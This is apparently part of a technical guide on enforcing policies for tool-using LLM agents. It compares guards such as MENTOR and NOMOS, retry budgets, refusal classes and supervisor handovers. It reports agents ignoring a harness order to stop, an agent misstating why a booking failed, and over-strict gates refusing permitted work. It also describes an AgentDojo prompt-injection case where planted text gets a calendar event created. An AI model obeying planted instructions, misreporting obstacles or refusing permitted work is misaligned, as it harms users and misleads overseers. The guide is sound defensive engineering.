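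The two models differ most in how often they predict long runs of refusals. A run of 50 refused calls would happen about once in 560 trillion refusals under the simple model, and about once in 350 under the mixed version. Anand and colleagues recorded a run of 50 while comparing other guards with MENTOR, their system for guiding agents through written procedures.

### How MENTOR guides an agent

MENTOR checks each call against the run so far, suggests a permitted call after a refusal, and prevents the agent from finishing while required work remains. It builds its rules in advance from a company's written manual. One model translates the manual into formal rules, and another writes sample runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program reports where the rules and labels disagree, and a third model coordinates the revisions. Agreement between the rules and labels doesn't prove that the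 rules match the manual.

The rules use temporal logic, which can express requirements about order. For example, a manual for business travel requires the agent to check the distance before it books a trip:

¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

W stands for "weak until". The formula forbids both kinds of booking until the agent checks the distance, and forbids them throughout the run if it never does. MENTOR applies the rule to each route separately, so a check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

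To track the history, MENTOR turns the rules into a finite graph. Each point represents the requirements that the rest of the run still has to meet, and each call and its result move the run to another point. The graph is a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which determines their results. Before any agent uses the graph, an algorithm marks each point's unsafe calls, which break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable, and its progressing calls, which help complete the required work. A separate solver checks argument values, such as the travel class.

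Suppose a user requests a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without an urgent reason. The agent tries to book a train, and MENTOR refuses, returning the rule about distance and suggesting the exact call to `check_distance`. The agent makes the call and gets 700 km, which permits a flight because the manual rules out flying only below 500 km. The agent then tries to book a business-class flight, and MENTOR refuses again and suggests the same booking in economy, which succeeds.

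The manual also creates *duties*, such as completing the booking the user requested. If the agent calls `done` before the booking succeeds, MENTOR refuses that call too. A failed booking attempt doesn't fulfil the duty. Even after allowing a call, MENTOR adds a reminder of the open duties and suggests a next call.

This addresses a gap in ordinary gates, which act on forbidden calls but don't detect when an agent gives up. It could also keep an agent from ever finishing if its duty is impossible, so MENTOR accepts `done` after a preset number of calls (25 in the main experiments). In the shop, a duty to refund every valid complaint would keep the agent working while a supervisor decided. To let the agent stop, the duty would need an alternative, such as "refund the customer or pass the case to a colleague". Anand and colleagues note that the formula must include any such alternative explicitly.

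MENTOR uses a model, the labeler, to convert the user's request and any free-text tool results into fixed labels, so it isn't a gate in the strict sense. Its verdicts are deterministic once those labels exist. In one set of tasks, a Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 2% to 7% with five open-weight models that had no training in labeling. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false.

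### How MENTOR compares with other guards

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on MANTRA, a benchmark of tasks governed by written procedures. AgentSpec enforced fixed rules that could use the history but did not suggest a next step. Progent had a model write and update rules about tool-call arguments. DynaGuard used a model trained to judge whether each call followed the policy.

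The main measure is Pass^5, the probability that all five runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The table gives this for Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, on office IT work and on retail tasks adapted from τ²-bench. The right-hand column shows the single-run success rate, averaged over four open-weight models and all four of MANTRA's domains.

| Guard | Pass^5, office IT | Pass^5, retail | Single runs, average |
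|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% | 51% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% | 36% |
| MENTOR, advice as text | 72% | 40% | 65% |
| MENTOR, advice and token control | 57% | 25% | 63% |

The Pass^5 figures have standard errors of 5 to 7 points, so the lead over AgentSpec on office IT could be partly due to chance. The retail figure of 40% is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists 25% or 26% for the same agent. The average over single runs is firmer evidence because it covers 16 combinations of model and domain.

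Commercial models also improved with MENTOR's text advice. GPT-5.4 mini's Pass^5 rose from 62% to 77% on office IT tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose less, from 64% to 72% on office IT and from 55% to 64% on airline tasks.

AgentSpec is the most useful comparison for a team with a hard-coded gate. It also uses fixed rules and reads the history, and Anand and colleagues wrote its rules by the same process as MENTOR's. The difference between their results therefore suggests that guidance matters, although the systems also differ in how they interpret text and check arguments. For Qwen3.6-27B, the largest of the four open-weight models, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR's text advice in single runs on office IT (84% vs. 79%) and retail (51% vs. 49%). An agent that can work out the next step alone may gain less from a suggestion.

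Text advice can also fail because a weak model may not follow it, so MENTOR has a second version, the *token shield*, which adjusts the probabilities of the tokens (small pieces of text) that the model can write in a tool call. It sets to zero the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progressing ones. It works only if the developer has access to those probabilities. The table gives Pass^5 for both versions, with GPT-4.1 as the labeler.

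| Tasks | Llama 3.1, text advice | Llama 3.1, token shield | Gemma 4, text advice | Gemma 4, token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office IT | 21% | 38% | 77% | 57% |
| Patient care in a game | 9% | 42% | 79% | 65% |
| Retail | 18% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Airline | 36% | 57% | 66% | 50% |

Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion parameters, did better with the token shield than with text in every domain, while Gemma 4 did as well or better with text. But on the bank tasks of AgentOrca, another benchmark, text advice helped Llama more. Its Pass^5, the share of tasks it completed in all five runs, was 0% without a guard, 43% with the token shield and 76% with text advice. Text can therefore help weak models greatly, but less reliably.

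### What stalls look like

The longest stall in the paper's appendix comes from an airline task. The user wants a one-way economy flight from Raleigh-Durham to Boise, with the passenger, bags and payment method from an earlier reservation. The agent, Gemma 4, starts by looking up the reservation and available flights, and DynaGuard refuses even these lookups. Abbreviated, the run goes like this:

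```
 0      look up the reservation            refused
 1      search direct flights              refused
 2      search flights with one stop       refused
 3-44   the same three lookups in turn     refused
 45     search direct flights              refused
        harness: 45 calls made, finish now
 46-49  the same three lookups             refused
        budget exhausted, no booking
```

DynaGuard refused the lookups on the grounds that the agent first had to list the details and get the user's confirmation. The policy requires this only for actions that change a booking, so the refusals were wrong. The agent also ignored the harness's instruction to finish. A counter that counted only consecutive identical calls would have missed this stall, because the agent kept rotating among three lookups.

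Agents can also stall after a correct refusal. In another task, the user wants business class on a 90-minute flight, which the manual forbids without an urgent business need. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight.

An agent can also finish the work and fail to end the run. In one run of an office IT task, the agent installed the software and archived the security scan as required, but DynaGuard did not detect the archiving and kept refusing `done`.

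Agents that stall propose more calls. On office IT tasks, Llama 3.1 proposed an average of 4.8 calls per task without a guard and 18.1 with DynaGuard. Qwen3's average rose from 4.3 to 13.3.

Agents don't always follow MENTOR's suggestions. In the patient-care game, the agent has to treat low magnesium with a suitable food, but only after it checks which foods are in stock. When Llama tried to give the patient milk, MENTOR refused the call and supplied the exact call for checking the stock. Llama made other calls, tried the milk again and never checked the stock, so the patient went untreated. With the token shield, the model couldn't write the forbidden call. It checked the stock, found cheese and gave that to the patient.

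### Why agents repeat refused calls

The best-measured cause of repeated calls is the text of the failed call itself, which the model copies. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the extra repetition remained. Error messages slightly increased repetition of tool calls but slightly reduced it in a programming task. The models were small and the calls were invalid rather than forbidden, so this doesn't establish how much copying contributes when a large model repeats a refund call that was refused.

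A missing explanation also contributes to retries. Feedback reduced identical retries in Sankar and colleagues' experiments, although not with their smallest model. The effect was larger for the coding agent that Woo and colleagues tested with a forbidden data service. Without guidance, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests per run with one model and 3.8 with another, but only one with guidance. Anand and colleagues also attribute the stalls with AgentSpec to missing guidance, but they didn't test it with a suggestion added.

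Anand and colleagues' explanation for DynaGuard's loops is more speculative. Its judge receives the calls that ran but not the ones it refused, so it has no record that it gave the same reason 20 times. They observed that agents repeat a refused call and receive the same explanation, but they didn't test whether giving the judge its earlier refusals would stop the loop. A hard-coded gate behaves the same way unless the developer includes earlier refusals in the state it reads.

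Training may also affect whether an agent retries. *Search Engines Never Say No* notes that Search-R1, which almost never withheld an answer, got no reward in training for answering "unknown". An agent trained only on completed tasks could similarly learn that another attempt is always better than stopping. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by retraining Search-R1 with a different reward.

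Sometimes the agent repeats refused calls when no available call can satisfy the requirement. In the Boise task, the judge required a confirmation before every lookup, and the agent had no way to meet that requirement. Two rules would also be impossible to satisfy together if one required action A before action B and the other required B before A. This explains why every attempt fails, but not why the agent keeps trying instead of reporting the problem.

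A log may not show whether the agent missed a permitted solution or had none. On one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept retrying against the gate and failed all five attempts, which could happen in either case. The shop can find out which it is by having a person try to complete the refused request with only the agent's tools. If the person can't do it either, a clearer description of the requirement won't help, and the refusal message should tell the agent to stop and pass the case on.

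## Limiting retries and ending the loop

A limit on retries has to cover every part of the system that can independently repeat a failed call. The network client inside the refund tool may resend a request that the payment service didn't answer. The agent framework may run the tool again after an exception. The model may read the error and issue a new call, and a job scheduler may restart the whole run.

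### How retries multiply

Suppose the client makes up to 3 attempts, the framework runs the tool up to 3 times, and the model makes 5 calls. If the shop's gate is in the payment service, every attempt reaches it, so it evaluates one refused refund 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 times. A scheduler that runs a failed job twice would raise that to 90. A gate in the tool wrapper sits outside the network client, so it would evaluate the refund only 15 times, or 5 if it also sits outside the framework's retries.

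*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports this kind of multiplication in a desktop harness that Joshi built. When a test relay answered every model request with an overload error, the harness sent 18 requests, because its request code tried three times in each of six rounds. The log recorded only "after 3 attempts". These requests went to the model provider, but nested retries of refused tool calls multiply in the same way.

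Code should never retry a refusal, because the same call gets the same verdict unless the state has changed. 40 of the 45 evaluations above are therefore wasted. The model can do better because it can read the reason for the refusal, then change the arguments or take a step that changes the state, such as asking for approval. A supervisor could approve the refund between two automatic attempts, but the shop can handle that case by waking the agent when the approval arrives.

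Retry code usually reacts to exceptions and certain status codes. The wrapper should therefore return a refusal as an ordinary tool result with the error flag set, and a gate inside a web service should return a status that clients treat as permanent, such as 403 instead of 503. Joshi's harness applies the same principle to model requests and never resends a request unchanged after the provider has rejected it as malformed.

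### Four kinds of failed call

Woo and colleagues classify errors as temporary, fixable or permanent, which covers most of what a wrapper returns when a call doesn't succeed. Payments need a fourth class for calls that may or may not have taken effect.

| Class | Example in the shop | Did money move? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary failure | The gate's database didn't answer | No | One layer of code repeats the call after a short wait, up to a fixed number of times |
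| Correctable refusal | No approval for this total | No | The model reads the reason and decides what to do |
| Final refusal | The order has a fraud flag | No | Nobody retries, and a colleague takes the case |
| Unknown outcome | The payment service received the refund, then timed out | Perhaps | Code finds out what happened before anyone repeats the call |

The result should carry its class in a separate field, because code that infers the class from the wording makes mistakes. Joshi gives the example of "Weekly limit, try again in two days", which matches a phrase for short rate limits, so the harness keeps retrying for minutes. For order 8841, the wrapper could produce this record:

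```
status:        refused
class:         correctable
rule:          approval_for_total
executed:      no            # yes, no or unknown
retries_left:  2
operation:     none          # set once the gate allows a call
message:       "Refund not issued. It needs a supervisor's approval ..."
```

The model needs only the message and the error flag. The harness uses the other fields to decide whether code may retry, to count refusals, and to link a later payment to the call that caused it. A temporary failure also needs a field for how long to wait.

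`executed` needs three values because a command that times out may still have run. In one of Joshi's tests, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and finished. In another, Joshi interrupted a command with Ctrl-C. The result marked the command as aborted, but it completed in all three runs.

### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the agent issues a refund of 80, which needs no approval, for a late parcel. The payment service pays the customer, but its reply gets lost. If the framework runs the tool again, the customer receives another 80. The gate doesn't prevent this even if it checks the call again, because the total of 160 is still below the shop's limit of 200.

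Like Sankar and colleagues' runtime, the wrapper should keep the call's reservation and not retry automatically. The shop could also have the gate refuse any new refund on an order until the outcome of the last one is known. The model then couldn't cause a double payment by issuing a new call.

Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that they store with each payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without paying again. The wrapper should create the key when it makes the reservation and use it for every network attempt at that refund. The client can then safely resend the request after a timeout to learn the result.

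The model shouldn't supply the key, because it might generate a new one for each call. A key built only from the order number, amount and reason also fails if a customer is owed 80 for each of two damaged items in one order, because the service would treat the second refund as a repeat of the first. When the service doesn't support keys, the wrapper has to search its payment records instead, and a person may have to settle cases that remain unclear.

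A crash creates the same uncertainty. Joshi's harness logs each call that has side effects before starting the tool. If the harness crashes before it records a result, the model later receives a message that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the call. The model receives the same message about calls that never started, which leads to an unnecessary lookup but can't cause a second payment.

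### Whether a retry needs fresh consent

A failed call can also use up the customer's permission. Yu and colleagues describe a run on the airline tasks in which the customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without asking again, and the gate refused because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked for a new confirmation, but it told the customer that a system restriction prevented the booking and transferred the conversation to a person.

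Yu and colleagues defend the refusal by arguing that a retry is a new act and needs its own authorisation. Without this requirement, the agent might respond to one error by changing the flight and to the next by changing the payment card.

The argument against this rule is that the customer had just agreed to the booking, and the format error had changed nothing. Asking again takes time, and as the example shows, an agent may not do it. The rule can also block a lot of legitimate work. Yu and colleagues checked it against recorded runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, and found that it would have refused five of the six calls to one tool (83.3%), mostly because an earlier write had used up the confirmation. Six calls are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen elsewhere.

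The risk of such changes is much smaller if a confirmation is valid only for the exact call that the customer approved. Sankar and colleagues require this match and still allow only one use. A shop that requires this match could let the agent reuse the confirmation if the tool guarantees that it rejected the call before doing anything and the corrected call means the same thing. For example, the agent could change the text "250" to the number 250, but not "3/4" to 3 April, because the customer may have meant 4 March. If the outcome of a call is unknown, its confirmation should still count as used.

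A developer can also define "the same" too narrowly. In Joshi's harness, permission to run a command outside the sandbox covers only the byte-identical command, so an extra space triggers a new request. This rule is easy to enforce and makes sense for shell commands, where a space can change the meaning. For refunds, it would mean asking customers about differences they can't see.

### Counting refusals

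A retry budget has to count repeated attempts at the same action together. If the shop keeps a separate count for each combination of tool and normalised arguments, an agent can request a refund of 250, then 240, then 230, and each amount starts a new count. Counting by tool and failed rule groups these requests, but it also combines refusals for a customer's two late parcels, so the second order might start with no retries left. The agent can also still get a new count by switching from refunds to store credit.

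The shop can avoid these problems by counting refusals for each combination of order and failed rule, whichever tool the agent used. A separate limit for the whole run catches agents that break one rule after another. With invented limits of two retries per rule and six refusals per run, the code could be:

```
function after_refusal(verdict, order_id):
    n = refusals.add(order_id, verdict.rule)    # stored with the order
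    run_refusals = run_refusals + 1

    if verdict.class == "final" or n > 2 or run_refusals >= 6:
        open_ticket(order_id, verdict)
        return END_RUN
    return CONTINUE
```

The count for a rule should reset when the missing fact changes, for example when a supervisor approves the refund. It shouldn't reset after just any successful call, because an agent could then clear it by looking up the order between refused payments. The count should be stored in the order's record, because if it were kept only for the run, a restarted job or a new chat would start again from zero.

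When the agent reaches a limit, the harness should take away its tools instead of asking it to finish. The agent in the Boise task ignored such a request and made four more calls. The customer still needs an answer, so the harness can either call the model once more without tools or send a fixed message. A fixed message avoids the risk that the model reports a refund that never happened.

### What a limit of two retries changes

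The simple model of what follows a refusal shows the effect of the budget. Its invented probabilities were 0.30 for a proper fix, 0.05 for a wrong call that passes, 0.15 for stopping and 0.50 for another refusal. With a limit of two retries, the share of proper fixes is

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 45%

By the same calculation, wrong calls that pass make up 7.5% and stops make up 22.5%. The remaining 25% (0.50²) reach the limit. The table compares these results with the mixed model, in which half of the refunds need only an approval and the other half have a fraud flag that no retry can remove.

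| Outcome | Simple model, two retries | Simple model, no limit | Mixed model, two retries | Mixed model, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | 45% | 60% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| Wrong call that passes | 7.5% | 10% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Stop | 22.5% | 30% | 20.5% | 61.1% |
| Cut off at the limit | 25% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Average refused calls | 1.75 | 2 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

In the simple model, the limit prevents 25 wrong payments per 1,000 refused refunds, but it also cuts off 150 cases that the agent would have fixed. Allowing only one retry would reduce wrong payments to 5% and proper fixes to 30%, and half of the cases would reach the limit.

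In the mixed model, the limit reduces the rate of proper fixes by only 0.3 percentage points and avoids about two-thirds of the refused calls. The loss is small because, after two retries, nearly all of the remaining cases are orders with a fraud flag, which the agent can't fix. If the gate marks fraud refusals as final, those orders don't need a retry limit, but a limit still helps with unfixable cases that nobody has classified.

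A retry limit can't compensate for a gate that lets wrong calls through. A wrong refund still costs 250, and the 15 in staff time now applies to every case that the agent doesn't settle. In the simple model, the first retry settles 350 of 1,000 cases and saves 5,250 in staff time, but 50 of those cases are wrong refunds, which cost 12,500. A retry saves money only if fewer than about 2% of the agent's next steps are wrong calls that pass. Because the probabilities never change in this model, the calculation is the same for every later retry, so the shop should allow either no retries or unlimited retries.

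The better remedy is to make the wrong calls fail, as happens with the gate that looks for evidence behind each label. The shop could also stop allowing retries once the agent changes the label. If the gate refuses a goodwill refund and the agent then requests the same refund as "damaged", a person would decide whether the new reason is genuine.

Sankar and colleagues' agents averaged about 1.6 refused calls per distinct action with bare denials and 1.4 with feedback, which suggests that most agents would stay within two retries. These averages could still include a few very long stalls, which a limit is meant to end.

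### Limits in existing systems

Published designs give the agent some chances to correct itself, but they differ in what happens afterwards. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) put rule-based guardrails around the tool calls of agents built with the LlamaIndex framework. The guardrails check arguments and flag missing or redundant calls. After a violation, the agent receives feedback and can retry up to a limit that the developer sets. If it runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

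The guardrails turned 19.9% of failed scenarios into successes and disrupted 0.5% of the correct ones. They did better than safety instructions in the prompt for all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. These figures cover the whole design, so they don't show how much the retries contributed. Most of the faults were ordinary mistakes, such as a missing call, rather than attempts to do something forbidden.

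Blocking an action without steering the agent may prevent an unsafe completion without producing a safe one. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer on 45 tasks, each of which had a safe way to finish. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. The best guardrail, a model that judged each action before it ran, reduced unsafe completions to 33.3% but left safe completions unchanged, so a net two tasks went unfinished.

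In the auto mode of the coding agent Claude Code, a classifier model reviews tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the program goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The session limit can catch an agent that alternates between allowed and blocked calls, which might never reach three blocks in a row.

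These limits apply to the classifier. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that fixed deny rules run before it, so a developer who relies on such rules should test whether their refusals also count toward the limits. Two unofficial guides, *Claude Code Auto Mode* and Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, agree that repeated blocks abort a session when no user is present, but disagree on when the counters reset. *Claude Code Auto Mode* says that both the consecutive count and the session total reset when the user approves an action, while Claude Almanac says that any allowed action resets only the consecutive count.

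Joshi's harness ends the agent's turn after several refusals and shows the user a notice. Joshi chose the number without evidence and lists the right number as an open question, because a low limit stops loops but also cuts off legitimate alternatives. Such stops may be rare in ordinary use. In logs covering about three weeks, 320 turns completed, three hit the step limit and the loop guard stopped one, but these counts are incomplete and come from one user.

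A framework can also end a loop without recording why. Agno's `StopAgentRun`, for example, marks the run as completed. A job scheduler that reads only that status won't restart the run, which is right after a refusal, but it won't alert anyone either. Joshi recommends that every turn end with exactly one recorded reason. The shop could use reasons such as "refund paid", "handed to a colleague" and "retry limit reached".

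### Handing the case to a person

Naik and colleagues send the person the complete history and all of the guardrail's feedback. A supervisor with a queue of complaints also needs a summary that makes the decision clear:

```
Order 8841: refund of 250 requested, not paid

Decision needed:    approve a total of 250 on this order?
Courier record:     delivered 14 days after the promised date
Already refunded:   0
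Refused attempts:   250, 240, 250
Customer was told:  a supervisor will look at the request

Agent's summary:    "Customer is upset about a late parcel."

[Approve 250]   [Decline]   [Read the conversation]
```

The facts from the shop's records come first because the agent's summary may repeat a customer's false claim. In Joshi's harness, an approval request likewise shows the program's own warning before the model's description, since a model can describe a dangerous command in reassuring terms. Joshi also suggests giving each request an identifier, so that an answer can't apply to a different request. In the shop, a click on "Approve 250" then covers only this order and this total. The gate should still recheck the refund before paying it.

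If people get too many permission prompts, they stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. It also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

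Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a test environment where their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than a supervisor who is responsible for the shop's money. The decline over a session is still a good reason to send supervisors few requests. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans differ from single commands in many ways, but the gap suggests that people may pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a series of small ones. The shop should therefore send one request per order after the retries, rather than one for each refused call.

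In the earlier example of 10,000 refund calls a year, the rule refused 169. If a quarter of those reach the retry limit, supervisors get about 42 requests a year and can read each one properly. A shop a hundred times larger would get about 80 a week and would need to keep cases that a supervisor can't change out of the supervisors' queue. Orders with a fraud flag should go straight to the fraud team, and technical faults should go to whoever maintains the gate.

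At night there may be nobody to ask. Joshi's rule for unattended runs is to immediately refuse any action that needs a person, and to make clear that nobody is there. The shop's agent could then put the request in the queue, tell the customer when to expect an answer, and end the conversation. That time should come from the supervisors' schedule, not from the model. In Joshi's overload tests, the harness displayed a time at which it would stop trying, but it had stopped about five minutes before then.

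## Finding wrong rules before they run

Retry limits and handovers contain the damage from a refusal the agent can't resolve, but they don't correct the rule that caused it. A gate applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, so if the shop's developer types 20 instead of 200, every customer owed 30 has to wait for a supervisor. Some wrong rules block the call that would satisfy them, so no retry can succeed.

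### The authentication deadlock

The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to start each conversation by authenticating the customer, which means looking up their user ID by email address or by name and postcode. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn this policy into rules, one candidate rule refused every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. It therefore refused the two tools for looking up a user ID, which are the agent's only way to authenticate a customer.

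The agent has to call one of these two tools before any other call can pass, but the gate refuses both, so every retail conversation would end without a successful tool call. Better wording in the refusal message wouldn't help, because the gate blocks the very step the agent is missing.

The fix is to keep the requirement and remove the two lookup tools from the rule's list. The shop could make the same mistake with the rule "no changes without a supervisor's approval". `request_approval` adds an entry to the supervisors' queue, so a gate that counts this as a change would refuse the only call that can lead to an approval.

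### How NOMOS turns a policy into rules

NOMOS works in four steps. A program splits the policy document into clauses, and a model proposes candidate rules for each clause. Another program then checks the candidates, repairing some and rejecting others. Finally, NOMOS outputs a report of every repair and rejection, along with the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The model chooses a condition, such as "the user has not been authenticated", from a fixed list and names the tools that the gate should block while the condition holds. In an earlier version, the model could phrase rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly the cases that the policy permits. The model reads the policy five times, and a majority vote drops candidate rules that appear in too few readings.

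The checks compare the names in a candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, and with two tables that a person prepares. One table lists the tools that can resolve each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads. The checks use no model or mathematical prover. Because they take milliseconds, the gate repeats most of them whenever it loads a rule file, including one edited by hand.

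### Five structural defects

The checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates. The defective rules all named real tools but could not have worked as written.

| Defect | Airline | Retail | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Removes that tool from the rule |
| The rule requires confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change something |
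| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Removes that tool from the rule |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |

The authentication deadlock accounts for all four retail candidates in the top row.

The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. The model attached this requirement to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed the customer's confirmation to check a flight's status.

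One retail rule compares the number of items in a request. The model also attached it to the tool that changes a delivery address, which takes no list of items. The τ²-bench version of NOMOS blocks a call if an argument the rule needs is missing, so this rule would block the tool permanently. In the version for AgentDojo, where attacks come from planted instructions, a rule with a missing argument never blocks anything. One rule there read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is called `recipients`. In AgentDojo's office tasks, five of the gate's six rule-tool pairings were inactive for this reason, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.3% without a gate.

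One rule for the airline tasks required authentication, but those tasks have no authentication tool, so the rule would block every call it covered. Rules that cover all tools can be just as arbitrary. When Yu and colleagues switched off the check for such rules, a rule about who qualifies for compensation was applied to the tool that books flights.

The percentages overstate how many different mistakes the model made, since the same faulty rule can appear in all five readings. In a separate test that gives a better idea of the checks' value, Yu and colleagues produced rules from a fixed set of candidates with and without the checks. Every rule could function when the checks were used, but without them 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not.

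The problem persisted with a stronger model. Six of the 91 candidate rules from a frontier model read an argument that the tool didn't have. Another of its rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call, but the gate dropped it when loading the rules.

### What the structural checks miss

NOMOS checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it misses deadlocks between rules. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, and the gate loaded it without an error.

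A shop could get there by adding rules over several months. Suppose one rule lets the agent call `request_approval` only after it has filed a damage claim, and a later rule lets it file a claim above 200 only with a supervisor's approval. Each rule is reasonable, but together they leave a customer with a broken 300 lamp stuck. A short program can search for such cases:

```
reachable = empty set
repeat until nothing changes:
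    for each tool not in reachable:
        if each of its conditions either holds at the start
           or can be satisfied by a tool in reachable:
            add the tool to reachable
report every tool that is still missing
```

Lookups have no conditions, so they enter the set immediately. `request_approval` waits for `file_claim`, which waits for `request_approval`, so the program reports both.

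Some commercial services also compare a new rule with the existing ones. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the service's strict setting rejects a rule that is too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective in combination with the others. The lenient setting checks only that the rule matches the available tools. For rules a model has drafted from plain English, AWS also looks for conditions that can never be met.

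Comparing names cannot establish that a rule matches the policy's meaning. The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy booking but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin. Both changes go through the same tool, and NOMOS's rule refuses both. Yu and colleagues audited 15 refusals from this rule. All 15 blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy clearly permitted at least four of those attempts.

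This mistake can also stop an agent from recovering after a correct refusal. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a different gate on the same airline tasks. In one task, the correct solution is to upgrade a basic-economy booking and then change its flights. The agent requested the flight change first, and the gate correctly refused. The agent could still have upgraded the cabin and tried again, but NOMOS's rule would refuse the upgrade too. The deadlock check doesn't detect this because its table lists no tool that can resolve the basic-economy condition.

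Comparing the rules with a hand-written set didn't expose the mistake either. The hand-written rules would have refused all 228 airline calls that NOMOS's rules refused in recorded runs, but their author had made the same error about cabins. Perfect agreement between two sets of rules can therefore result from a shared misreading of the policy.

Rules can be too weak as well. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to send an email, and an attacker's text told it to create a calendar event. The rule for calendar events checked only whether the user had requested some change, so the email request let the attacker's event through.

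### Replaying recorded conversations

Replaying recorded tool calls can catch some rules that are structurally sound but wrong. Yu and colleagues recorded an agent working without a gate, then checked its tool calls against the new rules. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they counted how many calls from successful runs the rule would have refused, and flagged the pairing for repair if the share was at least 90%.

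The one serious error that replay caught was in the telecom tasks. Under the policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The compiler reversed this requirement and produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. About half of all successful runs contained such a request, so the rule would have obstructed them at the decisive step.

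The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The condition makes sense there, because the customer should pay before the line is restored, and it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool in successful runs. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this protection, so the developer should fix only the condition's pairing with the payment tool.

The 90% threshold is less convincing than the example. Yu and colleagues set it below 100% because the faulty pairing refused 47 of 49 calls, and the threshold has caught nothing else. In the airline tasks, the rules would have refused 31 of 43 calls to the tool that changes flights and cabins. The refused calls included the permitted upgrades, but 72% is too low to trigger a flag. A team with only a few dozen refusals in its replay should read them all.

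Replay can't predict what a live agent would do after a refusal, because the recorded agent never received one. Suppose a recording shows a refund of 250, a message telling the customer the money is on its way, and a call that closes the case. A new rule would refuse the refund, but the replay carries on with the message and the closed case. A live agent might instead ask for approval, split the refund, change the reason or give up.

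For the same reason, replay can make a good rule look too strict. Most refusals in the airline replay came from the rule that each change needs its own confirmation. A live agent could satisfy that rule by asking again.

### Violations and task success

Yu and colleagues also ran the gate live, with a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model as the agent. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, because a gate tested against its own rules would look nearly perfect.

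| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of those calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Success in a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success in every attempt (five airline, four retail) | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Success in a single attempt without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

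Violations fell sharply in both domains. Part of the drop in the airline domain came from the agent making far fewer changes, because the gate refused 226 calls. But the agent also completed more tasks, which suggests that many of the refused changes would have made tasks fail. The gain in task completion is statistically significant when success means completing a task in every one of two, three or four attempts, but not for one attempt or five.

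The retail agent made almost as many changes as before, and its task success didn't change significantly. The share of tasks it completed without breaking the policy rose by 6.8 points, but by only 0.7 if one reads the confirmation clause as letting a single "yes" cover several announced changes.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the same ten airline rules raised single-attempt success from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the gate, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, compared with 413 without it. The large gain therefore reflects how often the unguarded agent did damage more than its skill with a gate.

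An audit found that the hand-written rules used to count violations also missed some in retail, such as a refund to the wrong payment card. Adding two rules raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The count still covers only the clauses that somebody encoded, and the compiler found no rules in two of the airline policy's eight sections and four of the retail policy's twelve.

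### When the agent finds the right target by reading

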